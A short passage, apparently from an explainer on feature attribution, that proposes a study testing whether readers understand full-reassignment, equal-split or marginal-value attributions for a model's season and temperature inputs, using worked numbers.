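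The researchers could then show full reassignment, the equal split or marginal values to separate groups and ask questions with correct answers. One question could be what the model would predict for an ordinary midwinter day. Season's value under full reassignment, −800, gives the answer directly. Another could be how much the prediction would rise if the temperature input were at its yearly average and the season input stayed the same. The answer is 960, the size of temperature's marginal value. Readers of the equal split see −400 for season and −560 for temperature. They can answer the first question only if they know to double season's value, and the second only if they add the two values. They might still prefer the equal split, so the study should measure preference and understanding separately.
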